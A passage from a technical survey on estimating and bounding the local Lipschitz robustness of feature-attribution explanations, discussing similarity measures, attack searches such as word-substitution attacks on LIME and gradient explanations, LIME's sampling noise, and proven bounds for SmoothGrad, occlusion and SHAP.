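Dividing a cosine-type distance between explanations by an L2 distance between inputs would thus give a smooth attribution its largest ratio near the edge of the neighbourhood, and that ratio would grow with the radius. The smallest input changes would hardly count, although dividing by the input distance is supposed to make them count most. If an L2 distance between explanations is instead divided by a cosine-type distance between inputs, the ratio grows without limit as the input change shrinks.

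Rank correlations and top-feature overlaps are unsuitable for dividing by the change in the input because they jump when two scores swap order. For example, the attribution (0.5 + x, 0.5 − x) changes smoothly with x. Moving x from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the scores by an L2 distance of 0.0028, which gives a ratio of 1.4. But the top feature changes, so the distance measured as 1 minus the top-1 overlap is 1, which gives a ratio of 500. Points closer to the tie make this ratio arbitrarily large. These measures are safer to use without dividing, within a stated radius.

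### Shifts to neighbouring pixels

A heat map has a further difficulty, because its features have positions. Kamath and colleagues, who consider the overlap of the top pixels too harsh on small shifts, propose LENS, an overlap that tolerates them. Let S be the set of the k highest-scoring pixels before the alteration and T the set after it. One of their measures is

w-LENS = |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k,

where N_w(T) contains every pixel at most w rows and w columns from a pixel in T. With w = 0 this is the ordinary overlap, and with w = 1 each pixel in T covers a 3 × 3 square. A second version swaps S and T.

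They used the 2017 top-pixel attack on Integrated Gradients. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the ordinary overlap was near 40%, but 1-LENS was above 90%. On larger ImageNet photographs with random noise, the ordinary overlap for Integrated Gradients was 0.26 on a normally trained network and 0.19 on an adversarially trained one, so the adversarially trained network looked less robust. Tolerating shifts with w = 3 raised the values to 0.71 and 0.73, which made it look slightly more robust instead.

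These high values are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. On MNIST, where k was 100, two random sets of 100 pixels would share about 13% of their pixels but have a 1-LENS of around 70%. For two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 227 × 227 photograph, the overlap would be about 2% and the LENS with w = 3 about 60%. Top pixels usually cluster, so these are not exact baselines for real heat maps. The LENS between attributions of unrelated images would be a better baseline.

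LENS can also be high when a map has visibly changed. For one MNIST digit, Kamath and colleagues compared the original map with two maps made after adding random noise. The map that looked less like the original to them had the higher 1-LENS, 1.0 against 0.99.

Their survey of human readers offers limited support. Participants saw a flower photograph with its original map and an altered one, and 70% of the answers counted as agreeing with LENS. These included answers that the maps were the same, that they differed but both fitted the photograph, or that the altered map was preferable. Only answers preferring the original map counted as agreeing with the ordinary overlap.

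The same idea works with the L2 distance, and so with the Lipschitz ratio. Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with the average over the square around it, and prove that this never increases the L2 distance between two maps. Suppose a map has a single score of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The ordinary L2 distance is 1.41 whether that score moves by one pixel or by 50. After averaging over 3 × 3 squares, the distance is 0.27 for a shift of one pixel and 0.47 for a shift of 50. Because averaging shrinks these distances, ratios are comparable only if they use the same square size.

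### Lists of words

For text, LIME typically shows the reader a short list of words in order of importance. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, tested how much the choice of measure for comparing these lists affects whether an explanation is judged stable. In one example, an attack on a patient's description of heartburn changed "a lot" to "a lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The similarity between the explanations before and after the attack ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across nine measures.

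The Jaccard index divides the number of words in both lists by the number in either. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, then the top two words, then the top three and so on:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · |A_d ∩ B_d| / d,

where A_d and B_d are the top d words of the two lists, and a smaller p gives more weight to the top of the list. In the loan example, the overlap is 0 for the top feature and complete from the top two onwards. Treating it as complete at all greater depths makes RBO equal to p, so the similarity is 0.5 or 0.9 depending on a setting the researcher chooses. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) prefers RBO because the alternatives it compared on the top five features gave a similarity of zero for over half the permutations.

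Burger and colleagues attacked LIME explanations of a text classifier's predictions on tweets and symptom descriptions. They ran 50 attacks for each combination of similarity measure, threshold and dataset. An attack succeeded if it reduced the similarity between the original and new explanations below the threshold without changing the predicted class.

In the follow-up, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) gave partial credit when a word in the new list was a near-synonym of the word it replaced. The table shows the success rates at a 50% threshold.

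| Measure | Tweets | Tweets, synonym credit | Symptoms | Symptoms, synonym credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Jaccard | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Jaccard, weighted by LIME scores | 0% | not tested | 2% | not tested |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| "Kendall" | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |

On the tweets, LIME is unstable in 88% of cases or in none, depending on whether the Jaccard index weights the words. We can infer little about the usual Kendall correlation from the "Kendall" result, because the printed formula counts the positions at which the two lists differ. If the last of five words moves to the front, all five positions change and the similarity is 0, but only four of the ten pairs of words are reversed, so the usual Kendall correlation is 0.2.

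The drop after adding synonym credit probably overstates the effect of the correction. Burger and colleagues rescored attacks that had succeeded under the ordinary measures, and those searches stopped soon after crossing the threshold. At the 60% threshold, for example, the successful Jaccard attacks on tweets ended at a mean similarity of 0.55, so a little credit was enough to bring many of them back above the threshold. A new search using the adjusted measure might find other alterations that succeed. The adjusted footrule is also flawed because it divides the number of places moved by the similarity in meaning. A replacement that keeps the old word's rank therefore adds no distance, even if its meaning is quite different.

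Part of the measured change may come from LIME's random sampling rather than the alteration. Burger and colleagues avoided thresholds near 70% because sampling variation alone comes close to that level on some datasets. Running LIME several times on the unaltered text and comparing the resulting lists with the same measure shows how much of the attribution distance is due to sampling.

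## How to search for the worst alteration

The local Lipschitz constant is the highest Lipschitz ratio among all altered inputs near the original. Researchers cannot try every alteration, so they search for the worst one. The true constant is at least as high as any ratio they find, but it may be much higher because the search may have missed the worst alteration.

Every search gives a lower bound on the largest ratio. A high result proves that the explanation is unstable, but a low one may mean either that the explanation is steady or that the search was weak. The estimate is the highest ratio found by any search, so further searching can raise it but not lower it.

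### Random sampling

The simplest search changes the input at random many times, computes the attribution each time, and keeps the highest ratio. It needs only the attributions, so it works with every attribution method, but it fails when the worst alterations are rare.

Random search can fail badly on a single ReLU unit, f(x) = max(0, x). At the input −0.001 with a radius of 0.2, the plain gradient has a local Lipschitz constant of 1,000. The table gives the median result of random searches of different lengths.

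| Altered inputs tried | Median of the highest ratio found |
|---|---|
| 40 | 127 |
| 200 | 420 |
| 2,000 | 878 |

This example has only one feature. With many features, random sampling has a second problem, which is that nearly all the alterations are about the same size. If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, the Euclidean distance from the original is almost always between 1.5 and 1.7. Dividing by the input distance then makes little difference, and the search never tests the subtle alterations that the division is meant to emphasise. Choosing the alteration's size at random first, and then its direction, avoids this.

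Huang and colleagues used subset simulation to estimate the share of alterations that are harmful, which is a separate task from finding the worst one. The method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones by setting rising thresholds for the attribution distance, so that perhaps a tenth of the inputs that pass one threshold also pass the next. Five such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. Plain sampling would need several hundred thousand attributions to measure that probability.

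### Bayesian optimisation and the 2018 experiments

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the ratios already measured, uses it to predict the ratio and its uncertainty at other inputs, and then tries an input where the ratio could be high. Like random sampling, it needs only the attributions. It suits methods such as LIME, where a single attribution can take thousands of model predictions. It works poorly when there are many features, since a few hundred trials are too few to change each pixel of even a small image once. It also works poorly when the attribution jumps, because the statistical model usually assumes that nearby inputs have similar ratios.

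Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimization for their 2018 experiments because most attribution methods take a lot of computation and cannot be differentiated from end to end. They set the radius to 0.1 and allowed 200 function calls per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which took longer to compute.

They first explained the predictions of random forests on standard tabular datasets, using only LIME and SHAP. In one pair of records from the Boston housing data, the inputs were extremely close but the explanations differed considerably. They then turned to a network that classifies MNIST digits. Random noise barely changed its class probabilities, but the explanations varied, dramatically for some methods, including LIME and occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. When they searched for worst cases on 100 digits, every method was affected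 significantly, LIME most of all. They attribute this to LIME scoring whole patches of an image and leaving most of them at zero.

The unequal budget favoured LIME and SHAP, which got the shorter searches. In the ReLU example, cutting a random search from 200 trials to 40 lowers the typical result from 420 to 127, so the same explanation looks more than three times as robust. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola still concluded that methods like LIME, which query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than gradient-based ones. Longer searches could only have raised the values for LIME and SHAP, so the unequal budget can't explain this ranking.

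Two other causes could still explain the ranking. The experiments used the plain L2 distance between attributions, which makes methods with larger scores look less robust. LIME also gives different scores each time it runs, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not mention correcting for this.

The last experiment used a ResNet and photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which have about 150,000 colour values. That limited the search to a few photographs, including the dog whose class probability was 0.7308 before the alteration and 0.7307 after it. Even a weak search can show that such a pair exists, but not how common such pairs are or how high the constant is.

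### Gradient ascent and genetic algorithms

Gradient ascent calculates which small change to the input would increase the attribution distance fastest, makes that change and repeats. A backward pass gives the direction for all pixels at once, so gradient ascent handles large images much better than Bayesian optimisation does. Ghorbani and colleagues used this method in their 2017 attack on image explanations.

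Gradient ascent requires full access to the model's internals and a differentiable attribution method, which rules out LIME. Plain gradients are also difficult to use because their rate of change is the network's second derivative, which is 0 almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the search has no direction to follow. The usual solution is to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search. The ratio should then be calculated on the original network, because the smoothed one may have different explanations. Gradient ascent can also stop at a local peak, so it is worth repeating from several starting points.

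Huang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which requires only predictions and attributions. It starts with a varied set of altered images and repeats three operations:

1. It selects images as parents, favouring those whose attributions have changed most.
2. It creates new images by exchanging half of the pixels between two parents at random.
3. It randomly changes some pixels of the new images, keeping them within the radius.

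An image that changes the predicted class gets a negative score, so it rarely becomes a parent. The search ends when the budget runs out or the results stop improving.

Their search maximises the attribution distance alone, but a researcher could maximise the Lipschitz ratio instead. They define the attribution distance as the reciprocal of the Pearson correlation and state that it is never negative. This can only be true if they take the absolute value of the correlation, in which case a completely reversed attribution counts as unchanged.

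| Search | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Attributions | Harmful alterations are rare |
| Bayesian optimisation | Attributions | There are many features, or the attribution jumps |
| Gradient ascent | The model's internals and a differentiable attribution | The method is LIME, or the network uses ReLU without smoothing |
| Genetic algorithm | Attributions and predictions | The budget is too small for many rounds |

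### When the attribution method is random

LIME removes random subsets of words or patches, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. If these scores typically differ by an L2 distance of 0.05, LIME's randomness alone produces a ratio of about 0.5 when the input changes by 0.1. The ratio rises to 50 for a change of 0.001 and to 5,000 for a change of 0.00001. It grows without limit as the alteration shrinks, even if the alteration has no effect on the explanation. A search for the highest ratio will find these tiny alterations, and its result will no longer be a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. SmoothGrad has the same problem because it adds random noise, but plain gradients and Integrated Gradients don't.

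LIME's explanations vary more between runs for some inputs than for others. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on the same input and recorded the top three features each time. On artificial data with eight features, different runs selected different features. On one message from an internet newsgroup, every run selected the same three words. Repeated runs on records from COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants, also mostly selected the same features.

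The number of random samples also affects how stable LIME's explanations are. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* compared LIME explanations based on 5,000 samples with explanations of the same unaltered texts based on other numbers between 1,000 and 7,000. The average similarity was between 71.5% and 84% on three datasets, and lowest for the longest texts. These figures reflect both randomness and the change in the number of samples. The paper also criticises earlier work by Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 samples, which made LIME look much less stable than it is with more.

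One way to control for the randomness is to fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices. LIME then removes the same positions from the original text and the altered one, provided both have the same number of distinct words. Any remaining difference comes from the alteration. The result holds only for that seed, so the measurement needs repeating with several seeds. The control is less reliable on photographs because changing a few pixels can move the borders of the patches that LIME removes.

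Running LIME repeatedly on the unaltered input gives a baseline for how much its attributions vary by chance. A search that tries 40 altered inputs returns the largest of 40 noisy values, so it should be compared with the largest difference among 40 reruns, not the average. Recomputing both attributions of the worst pair with new seeds also shows whether the search result was due to chance.

If the noise is independent between runs and equally strong for both inputs, it can also be subtracted:

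(true distance)² ≈ (mean squared distance between altered and original) − (mean squared distance between reruns).

For example, if the two terms on the right are 0.0034 and 0.0025, their difference is 0.0009 and the true distance is about 0.03. Without the correction, the distance would appear to be about 0.058, almost twice as large.

The better control depends on the question. A fixed seed isolates the effect of the alteration. But a doctor who opens two similar records gets a new random draw each time, so the instability she sees includes that randomness.

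### Replacing words

A text has far too many altered versions to check them all, even though it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. An average text in AG's News, a collection of news items, has 45 words. If an attack may replace 18 of them (40%) and has 15 candidates for each, there are more than 10²¹ combinations, even with the 18 positions fixed. Word-substitution attacks therefore replace one word at a time and keep each change that disturbs the explanation more. They miss pairs of replacements that disturb the explanation only when made together.

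TransformerExplanationAttack, which Ivankay and colleagues introduced together with their Lipschitz constant k for texts, works as follows:

1. It blanks out each word in turn and measures how far the attribution moves. Words with a larger effect come first in the ranking.
2. It masks the highest-ranked words and obtains 15 candidates for each from DistilBERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words.
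3. It inserts each candidate into the text and rejects it if the predicted class changes.
4. It keeps the candidate with the largest attribution distance if that distance exceeds the best so far, and moves on to the next word until it reaches the limit on replaced words.

The attack skips common function words. It needs the model's predictions and attributions but not its internals. To save time, it masks several words at once. For a text of 100 words with a limit of 15 replacements, masking five at a time requires three queries to DistilBERT instead of 15. With this shortcut and DistilBERT, the attack took about as long as its predecessor. With the full-sized BERT and no shortcut, it took roughly twice as long.

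*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* introduced the predecessor, TextExplanationFooler. It ranks the words in the same way, but takes its 15 candidates from a fixed list of near-synonyms and keeps only those with the same part of speech. The list doesn't depend on the sentence, so it offers "newspaper" for "press" even in "press the delete key", where DistilBERT suggests "hit". The part-of-speech filter should have rejected a noun in place of a verb, but the software may have mislabeled "press" as a noun.

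DistilBERT has the opposite weakness, since its replacements fit the sentence but may mean something quite different from the original word. In a film review, "good" and "bad" often fit equally well. The check on the predicted class removes some of these replacements, but the algorithm doesn't require the meaning to stay the same.

The choice of synonym matters more than the order in which words are replaced. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* tested this by randomising one step at a time. Replacing words in random order made the attack only slightly weaker, but choosing each synonym at random left it only slightly better than a completely random attack. A researcher with limited compute should therefore use it to test candidate synonyms.

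Ivankay and colleagues compared the two attacks on five datasets of news items and reviews, using six model architectures and three attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights, which set how much each word counts in some networks. Two of the architectures have no attention weights, which leaves 16 combinations of architecture and method per dataset. They varied the limit on replaced words from 1% to 40%, ran each experiment with three random seeds and plotted k against the share of words replaced.

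For most combinations, the newer attack raised the area under this curve by 0.3 to 1.5 (30 to 150%), so the older attack's estimates had reached only 40 to 77% of the new ones. The models and explanations were the same, so anyone relying on the older attack would have thought the explanations considerably more robust than they are. Ivankay and colleagues describe the new estimate as tight, but beating an older search doesn't show that the estimate is close to the true constant. They would also need an upper bound to show that.

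Their estimate is too low for another reason. By definition, k is the largest ratio of attribution distance to input distance, but the printed algorithm keeps the candidate with the largest attribution distance and ignores the input distance.

| Candidate | Attribution distance | Input distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 |

The algorithm keeps the first candidate and reports 4, although it has already tried an alteration with a ratio of 15. It can also miss a higher ratio as it replaces more words. Each further replacement may add a little to the attribution distance and a lot to the input distance, so the ratio may be highest after the first word. The reported k is a lower bound because the attack doesn't try every alteration and doesn't always choose the worst of those it tries.

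This may also explain why Ivankay and colleagues saw little benefit from more than 15 candidates. Extra candidates help the search find larger attribution distances, but these need not give larger ratios. Calculating the ratio for every text the attack visits and reporting the highest solves this problem. It requires a sentence embedding for each text, which usually takes much less compute than an attribution.

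A reimplementation of the attack also needs to correct the printed stopping rule, which compares r/|s| + 1 with the limit, where r is the number of replaced words and |s| is the length of the text. This quantity is always above 1, so the attack would stop after the first replacement. The intended formula is presumably (r + 1)/|s|.

Both attacks may replace the words that the explanation ranks highest. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* objects that this is bound to change the explanation, since a word that is no longer in the text can't appear in it. Its attack on LIME, XAIFooler, leaves the top words alone and requires them to remain in the new explanation. It replaces other words, starting with those whose removal affects the prediction most, and keeps the synonyms that make the new ranking least similar to the original. In a patient's description, it replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly"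 with "consistently". The prediction was still peptic ulcers, but "joint", from the symptom "joint pain", fell from third place in the explanation to 11th. A change like this is stronger evidence of instability than one caused by replacing the important word, although part of it may still come from LIME's randomness.

### Medical texts and more robust training

General language models are worse at finding replacements in specialised texts. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) adapted the search to three medical datasets: patients' reviews of drugs, abstracts of cancer research, and hospital discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III database. They masked each word and checked whether a language model's first five guesses included it. On the discharge summaries, DistilBERT's guesses included the masked word 58% of the time, compared with 87% for a model trained on clinical notes. DARE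 uses the best model for each dataset and measures input distance with a sentence encoder designed for medical text.

DARE also ranks words differently, by calculating the gradient of the attribution distance for all words at once instead of blanking them out one by one. This is faster, but it requires a differentiable model and access to its gradients. Texts in two of the datasets can have several labels, so DARE adds up the attributions for all predicted labels and requires the whole set of labels to stay the same.

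Ivankay and colleagues then tested whether training could make the explanations more robust. Adversarial training adds altered texts that are likely to cause misclassification. FAR, a method they had developed for images, also penalises the model when an alteration changes its attributions. The table shows the average estimated constants; lower values mean more robust explanations.

| Dataset | Attribution method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FAR |
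|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | Plain gradient | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| | DeepLIFT | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| | Attention | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.3 |
| Drug reviews | Plain gradient | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| | DeepLIFT | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| | Attention | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| Discharge summaries | Plain gradient | 3.1 | 1.9 | not tested |
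| | DeepLIFT | 2.9 | 1.9 | not tested |
| | Integrated Gradients | 2.8 | 2.5 | not tested |
| | Attention | 0.94 | 0.63 | not tested |

Adversarial training lowered the constants by 10 to 48%, and FAR lowered them by 38 to 76%. (The paper's text gives 40 to 60% for FAR, which doesn't match its table.) FAR used only Integrated Gradients during training, but it also improved the other three attribution methods. The altered texts were about as similar to the originals as before, so the improvement came almost entirely from steadier attributions.

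On the cancer abstracts, the added robustness from FAR came with a drop in F1 score from 0.82 to 0.73. The F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. On the drug reviews, the score rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92.

The gains from FAR are probably overstated, because the researchers used DARE both to create the altered texts for FAR training and to measure the result. A model can learn to resist one search and remain vulnerable to others. The researchers acknowledge that DARE gives no guarantee and that a stronger attack might succeed. The search was also limited. It replaced at most 5% of the words and considered five candidates for each (0.5% and three for the discharge summaries). Testing the FAR models with a different attack would have been more convincing. DARE also has the same flaw as its predecessor, because the paper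 describes a search for the largest ratio but the printed algorithm keeps the largest attribution distance.

Some individual texts have much higher ratios than the averages. In a review of the antidepressant Zoloft, changing "happier" to "anything" reversed many of the word scores. The printed similarities are −0.32 for the attributions and 0.99 for the texts, which gives a ratio of about 66. Because these similarities are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 132. The worst alterations found for the same review had ratios of about 13 after adversarial training and 1.5 after FAR.

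### Large language models

There appears to be no published estimate from 2025 or 2026 of a local Lipschitz constant for the attributions of a large language model. Researchers test whether these attributions are stable, but they don't search for the worst case or divide the change in attribution by the input distance.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after. The average overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, all old models now. Only one alteration was tried per prompt, so the worst overlap could be far lower. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) added random noise to the word embeddings of Microsoft's Phi-3 and reported how much each word's score varied on average. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive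 Language Models* (2026) compared attributions after paraphrasing, duplicating or reordering parts of the prompt. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) used adversarial inputs, but measured the influence of the model's layers rather than of the words.

A model that writes free text has no fixed set of classes, so extending the word-substitution attacks to such models would require a different check from the same-class one. One option is to fix the original answer and explain the probability that the model assigns to it for each altered prompt. The researcher would then have to decide how much this probability may change before the predictions for the original and altered prompts count as different.

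## How to bound the constant from the model

Searching gives a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, while a proof can give an upper bound. If a search finds a ratio of 3 and a theorem limits the constant to 40, the true value lies between 3 and 40. An upper bound covers every alteration, including the worst one. But it holds only if the model satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and it may be too high to be useful.

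### Smoothed gradients

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which turns jumps into ramps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* sets a limit on how steep these ramps can be. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature and a model f whose gradient is never longer than G. It then gives SmoothGrad the global Lipschitz constant

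L = G/(2σ).

The same constant applies to C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features. C-LIME makes many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, records the model's output for each, and fits an ordinary linear regression. With unlimited copies, its score for feature i is cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ², where a is a random noisy copy, which equals SmoothGrad's score. Standard LIME for tables is different because it can sort feature values into bins. Two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge may then get completely different explanations, however smooth the model is, as *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* points out.

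The stated constant is too low. With a single feature, the gradient of max(0, x) jumps from 0 to 1, and SmoothGrad turns this jump into a ramp with a steepest slope of about 0.40/σ. Here G = 1, so the stated limit is 0.5/σ and it holds. The gradient of |x| jumps twice as far, from −1 to 1, so its steepest slope after smoothing is about 0.80/σ. This exceeds the stated limit, which is still 0.5/σ because the paper defines G as a limit on the gradient's length, and −1 and 1 both have length 1. With σ = 1, for example, the smoothed gradient of |x| rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.080 at x = 0.1, an average slope of 0.80.

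The proof's constant is too small by a factor of two. At two inputs x and y, SmoothGrad averages the same gradients but weights them by different bell curves, one centred at x and the other at y. The two averages differ by at most G times the total area between the curves. The proof instead uses the total variation distance, which is half that area. Correcting the mistake gives L = G/σ.

A more direct calculation gives the best possible constant. If z is standard Gaussian noise and u is a direction of length 1, the smoothed gradient changes in that direction at the rate

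E[∇f(x + σz) · (u·z)]/σ.

The gradient's length is at most G, and the average of |u·z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The constant is therefore at most 0.80 · G/σ, and the function |x| reaches this bound. The original formula would be correct if G were the largest difference between any two gradients. That difference is 1 for max(0, x) and 2 for |x|.

Wang and colleagues derive another bound on SmoothGrad's constant from the size of the model's outputs. If |f(x)| never exceeds F, the constant is at most 2F/σ². This holds because SmoothGrad equals the gradient of a blurred version of the model, and blurring a bounded function limits its second derivatives.

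This bound is easier to apply because F is at most 1 if the outputs are probabilities, whereas G is difficult to find for a deep network. But it is about twice as high as necessary, because the calculation used for the gradients gives 0.97F/σ² here. For probabilities, we can halve the bound again by subtracting ½ from every output, which leaves the gradients unchanged and reduces F to ½. With σ = 0.1, these two changes lower the constant from 200 to 48.

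Both limits apply to an average over infinitely many noisy copies, but in practice people often use about 50. If SmoothGrad uses the same 50 noise values at every input, its score for a single ReLU unit is a staircase with 50 steps of height 0.02. The Lipschitz ratio is unbounded around each step, so this version has no finite constant. Drawing new noise at every input also makes the ratio unbounded, as it does for LIME.

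The theorem can still bound the attribution distance if we allow for sampling error. The typical error of an average over n gradients is at most G/√n, which is 0.14G for 50 copies and 0.01G for 10,000. C-LIME may need many more copies than SmoothGrad, because the paper's estimate of the number needed grows with the number of features for C-LIME but only with the logarithm of that number for SmoothGrad.

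The paper's experiments used two-layer networks on artificial data, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. For each test input, the researchers generated ten neighbours and recorded the largest distance between the explanations. The average of these distances fell towards zero as the number of noisy copies increased, and SmoothGrad needed only about 200 copies to level off. This shows that sampling error shrinks quickly, but the experiments don't test the constant, because the researchers did not divide the distances between explanations by the distances between inputs or compare them with G/(2σ). The networks also used ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so even the plain gradients had no jumps.

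### Guarantees for a fixed radius

A researcher who only cares about alterations up to a certain size can limit the attribution distance directly. For an alteration with L2 length r, the area between the two bell curves gives

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ 2G · (2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next table compares this limit with the one obtained by multiplying the Lipschitz constant by r.

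| Size of the alteration | Direct limit | Lipschitz constant times r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.39G | 0.40G |
| σ | 0.77G | 0.80G |
| 2σ | 1.37G | 1.60G |
| 4σ | 1.91G | 3.19G |

The direct bound never exceeds 2G, the largest possible difference between two gradients of length G. For perturbations smaller than σ, the two bounds are almost the same.

Wang and Kong's formula turns a limit T on the L2 distance into a minimum cosine similarity:

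cos(φ(x), φ(y)) ≥ √(1 − T²/‖φ(x)‖²).

Suppose the smoothed attribution has length 0.5G. The formula then guarantees a similarity of at least 0.95 for alterations up to 0.2σ. The guarantee falls to 0.61 at 0.5σ, and there is none at 0.7σ. The guarantee is weaker for a shorter attribution because the same change turns it through a larger angle.

For images, the guaranteed radius is small compared with the noise. If SmoothGrad adds noise with σ = 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the noise has a total length of about 2.8, but the guarantee depends on the ratio of the alteration's total length to σ. An alteration of length 0.05, or 0.5σ, could change one pixel by 13 grey levels. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each pixel by less than half a level, and rounding would erase it. Changing every pixel by 8 levels, the limit that Ghorbani and colleagues used on photographs,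 gives a length of 0.88, for which the formula's bound is 2G, the largest possible change.

Adding more noise would extend the guarantee, but the attribution would then describe the model's behaviour on images that are mostly noise. The guarantee does not cover whether that makes the attribution less faithful.

### Plain gradients

Without smoothing, the size of the gradient is not enough to bound the constant. Wang and colleagues state that if a model has the Lipschitz constant L near an input, the local Lipschitz constant of its plain gradient is at most proportional to L. They reason that no gradient in this region is longer than L, so two gradients differ by at most 2L. If x* is the altered input with the highest ratio, then

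λ ≤ 2L/‖x − x*‖,

where λ is the local Lipschitz constant of the attribution.

The formula is hard to use because its denominator is the distance to the worst alteration, which nobody knows in advance and which may be arbitrarily small. For the ReLU unit max(0, x), L is 1, but the local Lipschitz constant is 10 at −0.1 and 1,000 at −0.001. The worst alteration lies just past 0, so the formula gives about 20 and 2,000 at these points. The proof also doesn't cover ReLU networks, because it requires a continuously differentiable model.

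Even for a smooth model, no fixed multiple of L bounds how fast the gradient can change. The function f(x) = sin(100x)/100 never has a slope steeper than 1, so L = 1, but its gradient is cos(100x), which changes at a rate of up to 100. Replacing both 100s with a million leaves L at 1 and raises that rate to a million. The argument does show that max-sensitivity is at most 2L, whether or not the gradient jumps.

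If the model is twice differentiable, its second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and the local Lipschitz constant cannot exceed the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue anywhere in the neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues approximate this bound by using only the Hessian at the input itself, which can be badly wrong. In the sine example, the second derivative at x = 0 is 0, so the gradient appears stable, but it falls from 1 to −1 within a distance of 0.031.

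Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR) uses this idea to train more robust models by penalising the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. The evaluation used attacks on plain-gradient explanations of 500 CIFAR-10 images and summarised the resulting cosine distances by the area under the curve over several attack strengths. SSR reduced this area from 0.70 to 0.45, while ordinary adversarial training reduced it to 0.55. Directly penalising changes in Integrated Gradients reduced it to 0.12, but that model's accuracy was only 49.5%, compared with 81.2% for SSR.

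These results are evidence that SSR helps, but they do not provide an upper bound. In a ReLU network, the curvature that SSR penalises comes from converting class scores to probabilities, not from the jumps between the network's linear pieces. The experiments also compared gradients multiplied by the input, whereas the theorem concerns the gradients alone.

They also prove that their upper bound for SmoothGrad is lower than the one for plain gradients once σ is large enough, but a lower upper bound doesn't imply a lower constant. In their attacks on ordinarily trained networks, SmoothGrad had a clear advantage on ImageNet, with an area of 0.49 against 0.93. The difference was small on CIFAR-10, at 0.62 against 0.70.

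### Methods that remove features

Methods such as occlusion and SHAP compare the model's outputs with and without certain features, so a jump in the gradient doesn't necessarily make their scores jump. For the ReLU unit with a baseline of 0, the occlusion score is max(0, x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove bounds for this family of methods. They assume that the model has a global Lipschitz constant L. If a removed feature is replaced by a fixed baseline value, or by values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features, then

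‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − y‖,

where d is the number of features. This applies to occlusion of single features, SHAP and the Banzhaf value, which resembles SHAP but gives equal weight to every subset of the other features. For RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output over random subsets that contain it, the constant is √d · L.

The proof is easiest to follow for occlusion, where the score of feature i is

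φᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature i removed).

When the input moves from x to y, each of the two model outputs in a score changes by at most L · ‖x − y‖, so their difference changes by at most 2L · ‖x − y‖. If all d scores change by this much, the L2 distance between the attributions is 2√d · L · ‖x − y‖. SHAP averages such differences over many subsets, so the same limit applies. RISE averages single outputs instead of differences, which removes the factor of two.

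Two models show how loose these bounds can be. Both have L = 1, 100 positive features and a baseline of 0. The first multiplies each feature by 0.1 and adds the results. The second returns the value of the smallest feature.

| Method | Proven bound | Constant for the sum | Constant for the smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 20 | 0.1 | 10 |
| SHAP | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Banzhaf value | 20 | 0.1 | almost 0 |
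| RISE | 10 | 5.05 | almost 0 |

The bound is 200 times too high for SHAP on the sum, but only twice the true constant for occlusion on the model that outputs the smallest feature. Removing any feature from that model sets the output to 0, so all 100 occlusion scores equal the value of the smallest feature, and changing that one feature changes them all. SHAP divides the same output among the 100 features, which makes its constant 100 times smaller. The factor √d is therefore sometimes necessary for occlusion, but we can't use it to determine whether occlusion or SHAP is more robust on a particular model.

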